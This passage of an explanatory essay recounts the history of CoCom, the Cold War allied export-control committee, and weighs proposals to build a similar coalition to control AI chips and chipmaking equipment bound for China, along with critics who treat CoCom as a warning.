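# CoCom and Cold War export controls as a precedent for AI coalitions

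## How CoCom began and how it was built

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed on which goods and technologies to keep from the Soviet Union, its satellites and China. It operated from January 1950 until 31 March 1994 and had seventeen members at its largest. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Delegates agreed on lists of goods, and each government enforced those lists under its own law.

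CoCom returned to policy debates after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Firms in other countries also supply such machines, and within a few months Japan and the Netherlands had reportedly agreed to similar limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the standing forum for export controls, includes Russia and acts only by consensus. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, described growing interest among officials and experts in smaller groups of like-minded states, including calls for a new regime. CoCom is the obvious precedent for such a group, but an awkward one. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats its history as a warning that control lists grow, restricted goods leak out and allies quarrel.

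### The basic terms

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The exporter tells officials what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and they approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A control list sets out which goods, software and know-how need a licence, so officials do not examine every sale.

Deciding what belongs on an export control list is easy for weapons but harder for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that can cut a propeller for a ferry can also cut one for a submarine. Controls cover know-how as well as hardware, so blueprints or training may also need a licence.

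Even after a controlled item leaves the exporting country, it can still reach a forbidden user through diversion, usually by way of a third country or a front company. Governments try to prevent this with re-export controls, which require permission before an exported item moves on to another country. Extraterritorial controls go further and apply one state's rules to sales that foreign firms make from foreign territory. The best-known current example is the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology.

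Three kinds of item recur in the comparison with AI. AI chips are processors designed to train or run large AI models, and regulators identify them mainly by measured performance. Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that manufactures chips, most importantly lithography tools, which print the circuit patterns. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Customers can also use AI chips without importing them through remote access, which means renting time on chips in a foreign data centre over a network.

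### From an American policy to an allied list

The Allies ran extensive export controls together during the war, and the United States dropped many of its own after 1945. Some American officials thought freer trade would bring lasting peace. Others argued, with growing success during 1947, that American technology would strengthen the Soviet economy and through it the Soviet armed forces.

On 17 December 1947 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, sided with the second group. It called for an immediate stop to shipments to the Soviet bloc of goods that were in critically short supply at home or would add to the bloc's military potential. The Department of Commerce introduced export licensing for this purpose on 1 March 1948, according to the CIA's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a staff study of the allied system.

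Congress put the controls into a peacetime statute, the Export Control Act of 26 February 1949. The Act was only three pages long and allowed the president to restrict exports for national security, for foreign policy, or to relieve shortages and inflation at home. As Casey points out, it didn't mention coordination with other countries or require the president to check whether a buyer could get the same article elsewhere. Congress added that requirement twenty years later. Its absence mattered less in 1949 because the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and in some sectors the only one.

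Western Europe was the obvious gap in American export controls. Its factories were recovering, and it depended on trade with the East far more than the United States did. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, a loss the American economy could easily absorb. Cutting off old customers was a larger sacrifice for a European government, and it made little sense if neighbouring countries kept selling to them.

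American officials had sorted the goods that worried them into two lists. List 1A held items for complete embargo, and list 1B held items that could go east in limited amounts. In 1948 they began pressing the countries that received Marshall Plan aid to adopt matching controls. Section 117(d) of the Marshall Plan law dealt with goods bound for countries outside the plan. Harold Wilson, then the British trade minister, told Parliament that his government had been in touch with the Americans about that section many times over nine or ten months, and that Britain would bring more goods under export control for national security (Hansard, 1949).

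By then the British had drawn up their own list. Siegbert (1949), the deputy head of the Marshall Plan mission in London, reported in January that it covered 101 of the 161 items on the American 1A list. British officials were still studying some of the remaining 60 and did not plan to recommend others to the Cabinet. They also wanted other countries to join them before they acted. On 17 January 1949, at Britain's suggestion, the French called an informal meeting in Paris with Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. The British and French did not invite the Americans because they expected the others to speak more freely without them.

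The meeting produced little agreement. France and Britain wanted each country to settle its own list in consultation with Washington, as a matter of shared security. Some governments preferred to treat the American list as information and make no further commitment. A few took no firm position. According to the British account, the Italian delegate was almost inaudible and spoke only about Italy's recent trade agreement with Moscow. British officials also worried that publishing their controls first might damage their position in trade talks with Eastern governments while competitors carried on as before.

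American officials were content to let Britain lead because they believed that a British and French proposal stood a better chance than an American one. In Siegbert's judgement, the British were readier to take the lead than they had been a few months before. Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, gave both European governments a further reason to act. Early in 1949 they produced an Anglo-French list, which became the starting point for a wider negotiation. European governments therefore did more in the opening stage than accept an American design, contrary to the common picture of CoCom, though there was American pressure from the start.

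### Two tiers and no treaty

Writers date CoCom's founding to either 1949 or 1950 because its members built it in stages. According to the CIA's *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)* (1956), the members created a Consultative Group on 14 October 1949, agreed on a first embargo list on 22 November, and set up the Coordinating Committee on 20 January 1950.

The Consultative Group was the upper tier, where senior officials dealt with general policy and questions of principle. Below it was CoCom, the working body, where experts from the member governments debated definitions, technical thresholds and individual goods. The Consultative Group met rarely and eventually stopped meeting, while CoCom met all year round, so the whole arrangement came to be known as CoCom.

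Delegates in Paris had to agree unanimously to add a type of goods to the control list. Each government then wrote the entry into its own regulations, and exporters had to apply to their own government for a licence. For the most sensitive goods, that government needed the other members' approval before granting one, a procedure known as an exception request. If a firm broke the rules, only its own state could prosecute. CFEP's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), an American staff study, noted that members had always understood enforcement to be mainly the job of the country from which a shipment set out. CoCom paid relatively little attention to enforcement in its first two years.

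The members benefited from meeting mainly because each could find out what the others were willing to embargo, and so judge whether its own losses served any purpose. A government that gave up a sale had less reason to fear that another member had quietly taken it.

None of this was legally binding. *Hard Then, Harder Now* uses the usual term, a "gentlemen's agreement", and explains the arrangement as a concession to governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. A treaty would have required a public text and, in most countries, a parliamentary debate. In France and Italy, large communist parties would have led the opposition. The informality also suited the American executive, which did not have to ask Congress for consent to take part because there was no legal obligation to approve.

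The diplomats who ran the system also had a practical argument for keeping it voluntary. In the summer of 1950 Washington began to hint that it might withhold exports from allies that refused to embargo the goods it wanted embargoed. Bruce (1950), the American ambassador in Paris, objected that the United States could not claim to seek free agreement while it threatened those who disagreed. He also thought the threats were badly aimed, because Britain, which led the opposition in CoCom, had just received its licences, while Italy, which had cooperated, had not.

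The State Department made the fuller case against coercing allies that October, in a paper submitted to the National Security Council by its executive secretary (Lay 1950, *East-West Trade*). The department argued that an ally that signed under duress would not enforce the controls vigorously, and that controls on matters such as goods in transit depended entirely on vigorous enforcement. Denying American exports to an ally would also work only for products the ally bought from the United States, and could not stop a European firm from selling what it made itself. The department still wanted to use American licensing as pressure over the few items on which talks failed, but only after negotiations had finished. The argument over coercion therefore began in CoCom's first year, and Congress took it up in the Battle Act of 1951, which tied American aid to allied controls.

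### What secrecy was for

For more than three years the member governments did not admit that the committee existed. The reasons appear in Siegbert's telegram, written a year before CoCom began work. The European governments feared that the communist states would see the controls as a declaration of economic warfare, so they wanted to handle the matter discreetly. Those that had just signed trade agreements in the East could expect retaliation, and all of them could expect trouble at home. Secrecy let a minister deny that there was a concerted embargo and describe each refusal to export as a national decision.

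In early 1949, Britain planned to disguise export controls aimed at Eastern Europe. The controls had to appear in a published order, and the Foreign Office insisted that the order contain no hint of discrimination. But the trade and supply ministries could not examine every export of the listed goods to every destination. They therefore planned to require a licence for all destinations and, at the same time or shortly afterwards, announce open licences for the Commonwealth, the western hemisphere and the members of the Marshall Plan organisation. Exports to Eastern Europe would still need individual licences, although the order would not name the region.

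It is doubtful that the secret was well kept. According to Siegbert's British contacts, Polish negotiators already knew about the list in January 1949 and had come close to asking for a copy during trade talks. The allies probably did better at hiding which of them had agreed to what, which was the information that could embarrass a cabinet.

Because CoCom was secret, members of Congress who saw no sign of allied cooperation assumed there was none, and their criticism pushed the Eisenhower administration to disclose the arrangement. On 27 September 1953 Harold Stassen, the head of the foreign aid agency, sent Congress a report that described CoCom openly. The report rejected both the American belief that the allies were doing nothing and the foreign belief that the United States had forced the controls on them. An agency defending its own programme would naturally say this, but the telegrams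 of 1949 and 1950 support a good part of it.

The committee's proceedings stayed closed after that, and it never published its control lists. Casey notes that scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing different countries' national lists. In October 1954, for example, Britain issued an unclassified list of goods under strategic control that matched CoCom's embargo and quantity lists, though the CIA inventory marks the text of those lists as secret. The contents of the embargo could never be as confidential as the meetings because exporters had to know what they could not sell.

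### The members

Nine countries took part at the beginning: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway. Sweden and Switzerland attended the first Paris meeting but did not join the committee.

Canada, West Germany, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Japan joined in the early 1950s, Japan in 1952. That brought the membership to fifteen, which fits British trade minister Peter Thorneycroft's remark in July 1954 that some fourteen other countries had a part in the negotiations. Membership then stayed the same for three decades. In the first half of the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* described it as Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain. Iceland never joined, but Spain did in 1985 and Australia followed in 1989, bringing CoCom to its final seventeen members.

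Nearly all of these countries were embargoing the enemy named in their defence plans. Japan and Australia were outside NATO, but both were military allies of the United States. Members constantly disagreed over how much to control but seldom questioned the choice of the Soviet bloc as the target.

### The lists, from Korea to 1958

At first the committee sorted goods into three lists by how strictly it meant to control them. International List I covered embargoed goods, and International List II covered goods that members could sell to the East in limited quantities. The third list covered goods of lesser or unsettled importance. It developed into what officials later called the watch list, for goods that were legal to sell but whose movements they wanted to follow.

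Alongside this division, CoCom developed the division by subject that later writers usually describe. Members had used a reference list of munitions since May 1950. They created a separate International Atomic Energy List in July 1954 and a full International Munitions List in April 1955. The remaining list, the International Industrial List, covered dual-use items. It eventually included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and much else that civilian industry also wanted, and AI chips and chipmaking equipment would have belonged on it. Most of CoCom's quarrels were about the contents of this list.

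The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 led European governments that had resisted anything resembling economic warfare to accept a wide embargo. The members issued new editions of the lists in April 1951 and May 1952, and in September 1952 they set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China. By the summer of 1954, the embargo list for the Soviet bloc covered about 250 items, and another 90 were under quantity limits.

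That consensus broke down soon after the war. The Korean truce of July 1953 came just as shortages in Western Europe were giving way to surpluses, and manufacturers who had once had more orders than they could fill were looking for customers. In Washington, a policy review completed at about the same time found that adding to the lists was starting to bring diminishing returns and that enforcement was weak. There was room for a bargain, since the British wanted shorter lists and the Americans wanted members to enforce the remaining controls properly.

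Stassen and Thorneycroft reached the agreement in the first week of July 1954. Their agreed minute, which the State Department (1954) sent to its embassies, called the deletions "peel-off" and the additions "peel-on". Britain agreed to control deals in strategic goods arranged by British merchants, even if the goods never entered Britain. Other members were to stop controlled goods from being diverted to the East while in transit through their ports. The two governments also agreed to use the controls Britain still lacked as leverage to get the other members to adopt the transit rules, and to keep this plan secret from them.

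Much of the haggling was very specific. The compromise then before CoCom would have allowed the sale to the bloc of up to 150,000 tons of merchant ships, with speeds of no more than 15 knots. The British thought agreement might require 200,000 tons and 16 knots. The two sides put off a decision on rolling mills until December so that their intelligence services could examine the case for an embargo.

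Thorneycroft announced the outcome to the House of Commons on 26 July, with effect from 16 August, as Hansard (1954) records:

| List for the Soviet bloc | Before | From 16 August 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | about 250 items | 170 items |
| Quantity limits | 90 items | 20 items |
| Watch list | figure not given | 60 items |

Wilson, now in opposition, replied that such figures might mean very little. He had a point, because one item could be a single instrument or a whole class of machinery. When asked whether cutting the number of items by a third meant a cut of a third in value, Thorneycroft said the two were hard to compare because the members had also redefined many of the remaining entries. A redefinition could free more trade than a deletion. The counts are therefore a fair guide to the direction of policy, but not to how much trade it affected.

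CoCom cut the lists again in 1958, but the numbers for that round are less certain. An undated Time report, probably from that year, predicted that about 80 items would come off an embargo list of more than 200. The goods included trucks, cars, ships, nearly all raw materials and some machine tools. A starting figure above 200 is hard to reconcile with the 1954 figure of 170, unless the magazine was counting additions made in between or entries from the other lists. Time's *Cutting the List*, probably from the same year, reported that the committee had argued for five months. European businessmen complained that the embargo had not noticeably stunted Soviet industry, that it had driven China closer to Moscow, and that it had lost them markets they needed.

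From the late 1950s, the committee generally restricted only goods with a clear military use. It occasionally widened the embargo, as it did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but never made it as broad as the Korean War lists.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1947 | The US National Security Council calls for a halt to strategic exports to the Soviet bloc |
| 17 January 1949 | Seven European governments discuss common controls in Paris, without the United States |
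| 26 February 1949 | The US Export Control Act becomes law |
| 14 October 1949 | The allies create the Consultative Group |
| 22 November 1949 | They agree their first embargo list |
| 20 January 1950 | CoCom begins as the group's working committee |
| June 1950 | The Korean War starts, and a wider embargo follows |
| 18 September 1952 | ChinCom takes over the China embargo |
| 27 September 1953 | The US government discloses CoCom's existence |
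| 16 August 1954 | The first large cut in the lists takes effect |
| 1958 | Members cut the lists a second time |
| 31 March 1994 | CoCom ceases to operate |
| 1996 | The Wassenaar Arrangement begins work |

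## The case for a new CoCom for AI

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created the best opportunity for a new CoCom in three decades. Within weeks, American allies stopped selling Russia not only weapons and listed dual-use items but also ordinary commercial goods that its industry relied on. Many of them had told Washington for years that their laws did not allow such controls.

In *COCOM's daughter?*, published in the trade journal WorldECR in May 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed that the allies make this cooperation permanent before it faded. Wolf had run export controls at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was then a researcher at Georgetown University. The US government took up the idea that June, when Alan Estevez, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, made a new regime one of his priorities (Export Compliance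 Daily, *US Has 'Great Momentum' Toward New Export Control Regime, BIS Leader Says*, 2022). American officials had begun approaching allies by late July (Fortnam, *New export control regime requirements*, 2022), but advocates were still calling for a new regime four years later.

### What Wolf and Weinstein proposed

The members would be "techno-democracies", democratic countries that produce advanced technology. Wolf and Weinstein left the choice of founding members open. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (August 2022), Weinstein suggested starting with the 38 countries that had joined the controls on Russia. She thought Taiwan was essential because the world's largest semiconductor company is there. Other countries along the supply chain could join later.

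The WorldECR article set out a test for what the regime could control. A measure would qualify if it served a traditional purpose, such as stopping the spread of missile technology, that Russia could block in the existing regimes. It would also qualify if it dealt with one of four newer problems:

- China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies, where this threatens national security
- weak points in allied supply chains
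- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- Chinese and Russian policies of drawing on civilian technology for their armed forces, known as military-civil fusion

Members would agree on lists of goods, software and know-how to control, as CoCom's members did. They would also control sales of unlisted items to particular buyers or for particular uses. Wolf and Weinstein thought these extra controls were necessary because many of the items that worried them are widely available and mostly harmless.

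The proposal resembles CoCom more in its choice of members and targets than in its procedure, and it gives much less detail on how members would make decisions. Wolf and Weinstein objected to the existing regimes' consensus rule because it gives Russia a veto, but they proposed no voting rule of their own. Members would align their licensing policies and coordinate enforcement, but the plan has no equivalent of CoCom's exception requests, which let governments block one another's most sensitive sales. It includes the lessons of CoCom in a list of questions for later study.

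The United States could take part without a new statute, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already calls for it to participate in multilateral export control bodies and to get other governments to adopt controls consistent with American policy. Outside the new rules on Russia and Belarus, most allies had no power to control unlisted goods bound for a named country, so their legislatures would have to act. In return, members would trade controlled goods more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. The United States had already given its partners this exemption in the controls on Russia.

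Wolf and Weinstein warned that a regime that tried to do everything at once would probably fail. They wanted willing governments to begin by writing down the export controls they already applied to Russia, and then to draw up a charter. The first new control would probably cover sales to military buyers in countries under arms embargoes, which several allies already restricted in some form.

The best evidence that a like-minded group can work comes from the Australia Group, the existing regime for chemical and biological weapons. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, noted that it is the only one of the four main regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member, and that it was the only one to have substantially changed its controls in recent years, adding items such as novichok nerve agents and software for making DNA. This is a good argument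 for leaving hostile states out, but it is weaker evidence about chips, because governments agree far more readily that nerve agents are dangerous than that memory chips are.

### Suppliers, backfilling and stockpiles

All the proposals make the same economic argument, which begins with how few countries make the essential products. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) names the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as holders of important chokepoints in the supply of chips and AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that cutting-edge AI chips require. Weinstein recounted that the general manager of a Chinese rival told a state newspaper his firm could not copy ASML's lithography machines even with the blueprints. Half a dozen governments could therefore cut off much of the supply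 if they acted together.

If the United States restricts exports alone, foreign firms can make the sales that American firms have to refuse, which is called backfilling. After the American rules of October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies suggested that the rules would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm. Trade lawyer Clete Willems described these statements to a House committee, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. Although the statements were forecasts by interested parties rather than sales figures, foreign firms did have an opening.

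The gap between American and allied controls remained after Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own in 2023, because theirs covered only specific machines. Wolf found that by May 2024 no other country had matched the American limits on helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, sending them unlisted goods, or selling to the Chinese firms on the American blacklist. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still do work that was illegal for their American competitors.

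Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to delay backfilling. Wolf expected the rule to work well in the short term, then fail as foreign manufacturers replaced American parts and tools. How quickly it failed would depend on the product. Unilateral controls would also give American companies a reason to develop new technology abroad.

Even when allies agree to match American controls, a delay between announcement and enforcement gives the target time to stock up. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

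Not all of that increase was stockpiling. The figures cover every kind of chipmaking equipment, and China was already building dozens of factories, many of them for simpler chips that the controls did not target. The older models of ASML's immersion lithography tools are a clearer case. The Netherlands did not require licences for them until September 2024. In the meantime Chinese firms bought them in quantity and, by printing a single layer in several passes, used them to make more advanced chips than the machines could normally produce. Chen and Tozzi describe the episode in *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in Just Security in July 2026.

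A common list that took effect everywhere on the same day would remove both the backfilling and the head start. It would need a common licensing policy, because two governments can list the same machine but treat license applications differently. American officials generally presume that they will deny licenses for controlled chips for China. Japan reportedly did not adopt that presumption for its 2023 equipment controls, according to Allen and Goldston. CoCom dealt with this problem through its exception requests, and none of the main modern proposals includes a mechanism that strong.

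A standing forum could even make stockpiling worse. In *COCOM 2.0*, a proposal for the think tank Carnegie India, Bhandari (2024) conceded that a body with many participants would take time to reach major decisions, and that the affected Chinese firms would probably build up supplies in the meantime. To avoid this, members would have to negotiate quietly and act together. CoCom's closed meetings made that easier than a public legislative process would have.

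### Later designs and the dispute over scope

Bhandari's main concern was that allies and companies had nowhere to discuss American controls before Washington issued them. His proposed regime would be a consultative forum where chip firms would attend as observers and comment on draft rules. Their comments might catch technical mistakes in the rules. After October 2022, for example, American firms designed slightly weaker chips that complied with the rules but were still good enough to train AI models in China. But observers with customers in China would also learn about new controls early, which would make secrecy harder.

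Bhandari also wanted to include countries that make no chipmaking equipment, because controlled goods can pass through them. His example was Singapore, where sales by some leading American chip firms rose fivefold in a year. He suggested that Chinese subsidiaries there may have helped firms get around the controls, though the sales figures alone cannot show where the chips ended up.

By contrast, the "CoCom 2.0" that Chen and Tozzi proposed in Just Security would have six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would start with chipmaking equipment and later expand along the semiconductor supply chain. Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, had urged the Commerce Department to build small coalitions of this kind, sector by sector, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export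 Control Forums* (2025).

The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, could provide a legal basis for the plan. It would direct the secretary of state to identify shared objectives with allies and to align controls on equipment, materials and chip design software. Chen and Tozzi would reward cooperation through trade agreements. In its agreement with the United States, Taiwan gets better access to the American market and agrees to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own export law. Chen and Tozzi also supported a companion bill, the MATCH Act, which would extend American controls to sales by firms from countries that refused to cooperate.

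The proposals differ most on what the regime should address besides military power. Wolf and Weinstein included human rights. Weinstein justified this with the example of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that continued to thrive after the United States, acting alone, blacklisted it over abuses in Xinjiang. Neither Bhandari nor Chen and Tozzi include human rights in their designs. Including them would give the regime a purpose that does not depend on seeing China as a military threat. It would also extend controls to cameras, facial recognition and DNA sequencers. These have many ordinary uses and many suppliers, so a group of six countries chosen for their chip industries could do little to restrict them.

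Economic security is harder to separate from the military case. Chen and Tozzi want the regime to stop China from dominating the market for the older, "foundational" chips found in cars and refrigerators, partly because advanced weapons use them too. Wolf and Weinstein also put supply chains and economic dominance on their list. They insist that the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but admit that security and trade policy would be difficult to tell apart. Benson and Mouradian, in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, would go further, adding investment screening and coordinated industrial strategy. According to Fortnam, several former Commerce officials in 2022 instead wanted a regime with few members and a narrow scope.

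The narrower agenda is more likely to win early agreement. Each added purpose extends the controls to more goods, involves more domestic interests, and gives a reluctant government another reason to suspect that Washington is seeking commercial advantage.

### CoCom as a qualified success

Advocates also need some reason to think that an allied regime can deny technology to a rival. Galeev and Sastry offer one in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. They call CoCom the longest case study of high-technology controls in a contest between great powers, and judge that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They acknowledge that the controls leaked, and their account includes smuggled mainframes and a long record of complaints from officials. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats CoCom as a warning because of the same leaks.

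Proponents of a new CoCom for AI argue that the original shows countries must enforce export controls together to keep technology from a rival. They cite a former head of the American export control bureau, who compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river". CoCom regularly brought together the leading technological powers, which could otherwise have undercut one another's controls.

Galeev and Sastry also argue that governments must be able to track controlled goods after they leave the factory. CoCom could not, and smugglers evaded its controls through transshipment and false declarations about the final user. Controls on AI chips have the same weakness, since American officials do not know where exported chips are. A chip registry, which other researchers have proposed, would help, as would checks on remote access and on data centres in countries such as Malaysia. None of the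 three main designs includes a tracking system, though this matters less for Chen and Tozzi's regime, which would begin with large machines that need specialist servicing.

Their last lesson is to keep expectations modest. CoCom had nearly ideal conditions, with a world divided into two blocs and decades to develop its institutions, and it still could not enforce its rules perfectly. The Soviet Union also wasted much of what it obtained. According to the archives, a truck plant, a military factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be competing for the same IBM computer. A better organised rival would get more from each leak, and China is trying to coordinate its provinces to do this. It can also retaliate with its rare earths and recruit engineers from ASML and from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker.

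Weinstein reached a similar conclusion from the Russian case. Exports to Russia fell after the invasion even from countries that had not joined the sanctions, but she warned that the same approach to China would yield "vastly different results". Advocates of a new regime therefore argue mainly that joint controls would delay China for longer than American controls alone, and at less cost to American firms.

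### What the allies would have to want

All three designs make assumptions about why allies have held back. Bhandari treats the problem largely as a lack of consultation. On this view, governments resent rules they had no part in writing, and taking part in the decisions would give them more influence and more warning. That would help with surprise announcements but do little for a government whose real objection is losing the Chinese market.

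Chen and Tozzi promise allies common rules and fairer competition. But these would benefit American firms most, because they already face the strictest controls. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would give up an advantage. As Just Security points out, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's machines, but ASML would lose those buyers. The Dutch cabinet has already objected that the MATCH Act infringes Dutch sovereignty. Chen and Tozzi reply that countries would be exercising their sovereignty by adopting the controls in national law, and that doing so would also remove China's grounds for punishing firms that comply with American rules.

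Wolf and Weinstein's plan depends on allies coming to share the American view of the threat. Wolf has since said that most people he met at export control conferences abroad saw no security reason for the American controls, and that many suspected a plan to help American companies. One summary of their attitude was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He cautioned that this was a generalisation from conference audiences, and that officials may speak differently in private. He proposes persuading allies that chips and chipmaking machines contribute to the design of weapons that their own forces might face. He argues that no ally will adopt controls just to help American industry.

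Allied law is less of an obstacle than the 2022 proposal suggested. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that the Netherlands and Japan cannot unilaterally control goods outside the Wassenaar lists, but both did so in 2023 under existing legislation. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after the invasion of Ukraine they had used powers they previously thought insufficient. Legal gaps remain, especially in controls on particular buyers and on services, but a lack of political will now looks like a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal authority.

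Costs help explain that. Between 2016 and 2024, ASML's equipment sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world. In 2025, partly under American pressure, the Dutch government took control of the chip company Nexperia from its Chinese owner. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) concludes that the United States can sustain an allied regime only if it acknowledges and offsets these uneven losses. Wolf likewise recommends lower trade barriers and better market access for members. In April 2026, EU governments were still divided over Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that offered access to AI chips. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that their main worry was ending up under a new export control regime.

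## The case that CoCom is a warning

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who teach government at Dartmouth College, advise Washington not to build a new CoCom. Mastanduno wrote a well-known history of the original. His 2025 article with Lind, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draws three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, controlled goods reach the target anyway, and allies quarrel.

Each problem makes the next one worse. A longer list means more licence applications, so officials enforce it less well. It also covers goods that allied governments think are harmless and don't much want to police. When those goods are exported anyway, American officials are tempted to apply their own rules to foreign firms. They did so over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, and European governments told their firms to ignore those rules.

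CoCom operated under better conditions than exist today. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of their total. Even so, CoCom could not stop Toshiba from selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. Lind and Mastanduno add that the Soviet economy made poor use of the technology it obtained, while Chinese firms are good at absorbing and improving it.

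Mastanduno and Lind would both keep export controls. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a November 2025 podcast from the Texas National Security Review, Mastanduno said controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list short and expect only modest results. Lind added that the delay controls cause helps only if the United States uses it to improve its own research, regulation and workforce.

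### The argument against a formal regime

Most advanced economies have close ties to the United States and depend heavily on trade with China. A formal regime aimed at China would make them choose between the two, or appear to. European governments hesitated in 1949, when the threat was nearer and they had less trade to lose. Lind and Mastanduno expect some states to decline an invitation today, perhaps including South Korea, and they expect Washington to respond with sanctions. South Korean firms have already cut exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but Seoul has not passed such controls itself. An invitation would force the South Korean government to take a public position.

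They also fear that Washington would be tempted to use a standing body for wider aims, such as the human rights and supply chain goals in Wolf and Weinstein's plan.

This advice is in tension with the rest of their article. They list CoCom's regular meetings and common decisions as advantages that today's arrangements lack, and they blame country-by-country negotiation for the delays that let Chinese firms stockpile. CoCom had those advantages without a treaty, and its members at first kept its existence secret. Their objection is therefore stronger against a public club with a charter than against a working group of officials who meet quietly. But such a group would be as hard to keep secret as CoCom was.

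### From products to know-how

The first cause they give for the list's growth is the overlap between civilian and military industry. CoCom tried to block exports of military technology without restricting ordinary trade, but American planners increasingly saw civilian technology as a source of military strength.

The Bucy Report turned that view into policy. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired a Pentagon task force that studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished goods. A buyer who learns how to make a machine can then make better ones, and the seller can't take the knowledge back.

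The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. Product sales without detailed operating data also ranked low, because engineers could rarely work out current production methods by taking a product apart. The task force wanted tight control of "keystone" equipment, the specialised machine that completes a production line. Today's controls on lithography tools follow much the same reasoning.

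Know-how is harder than products to classify as civilian or military, so controls on it reach further. In the late 1970s the Pentagon began building the Militarily Critical Technologies List around fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. According to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, the list covered technologies that the Pentagon thought had "present or future utility" in military systems. That test excludes very little, yet the Reagan administration proposed expanding the list (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

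The Bucy task force had asked for fewer controls on products in return. It complained that the American list was still too long after three years of reductions, and it wanted officials to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list so that they could concentrate on the most dangerous transfers. The US government was slower to act on that half of the advice. In 1987 the American list still had 240 entries over 128 pages, including a catch-all entry that covered photographic film. The National Academies found that nobody had completely overhauled the list since the system began.

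Much of this growth was in the American list rather than CoCom's. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study for Congress, judged that the plan for a critical technologies list that the allies would also enforce was "far from being fulfilled". American critics thought the proposed list was too broad, and allied governments disagreed with the White House about what was militarily significant.

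The argument for controls spread to ordinary goods. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States urged its allies to tighten controls on personal computers. Mastanduno explains on the Texas National Security Review podcast that if the Soviets could not buy a supercomputer, they might link personal computers together and get close to the same capacity. The allies replied that personal computers were on sale on every street corner.

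The Bucy Report had also warned that even commercial use of computers gave the Soviets trained programmers and experience managing complex systems. Lind and Mastanduno read this as a case for controlling ordinary computers. The passage makes the narrower point that inspections and other safeguards cannot prevent such learning.

### Crises and domestic politics

Presidents also used export controls to express disapproval. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed controls for foreign policy as well as national security, with separate criteria for each. Carter and Reagan used foreign policy controls to respond to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. Carter justified his partial grain embargo of 1980 on both grounds, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought this had helped confuse the two. Companies complained that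 they could not plan around controls that were repeatedly imposed and lifted. CoCom partners objected when the United States presented foreign policy goals as security needs.

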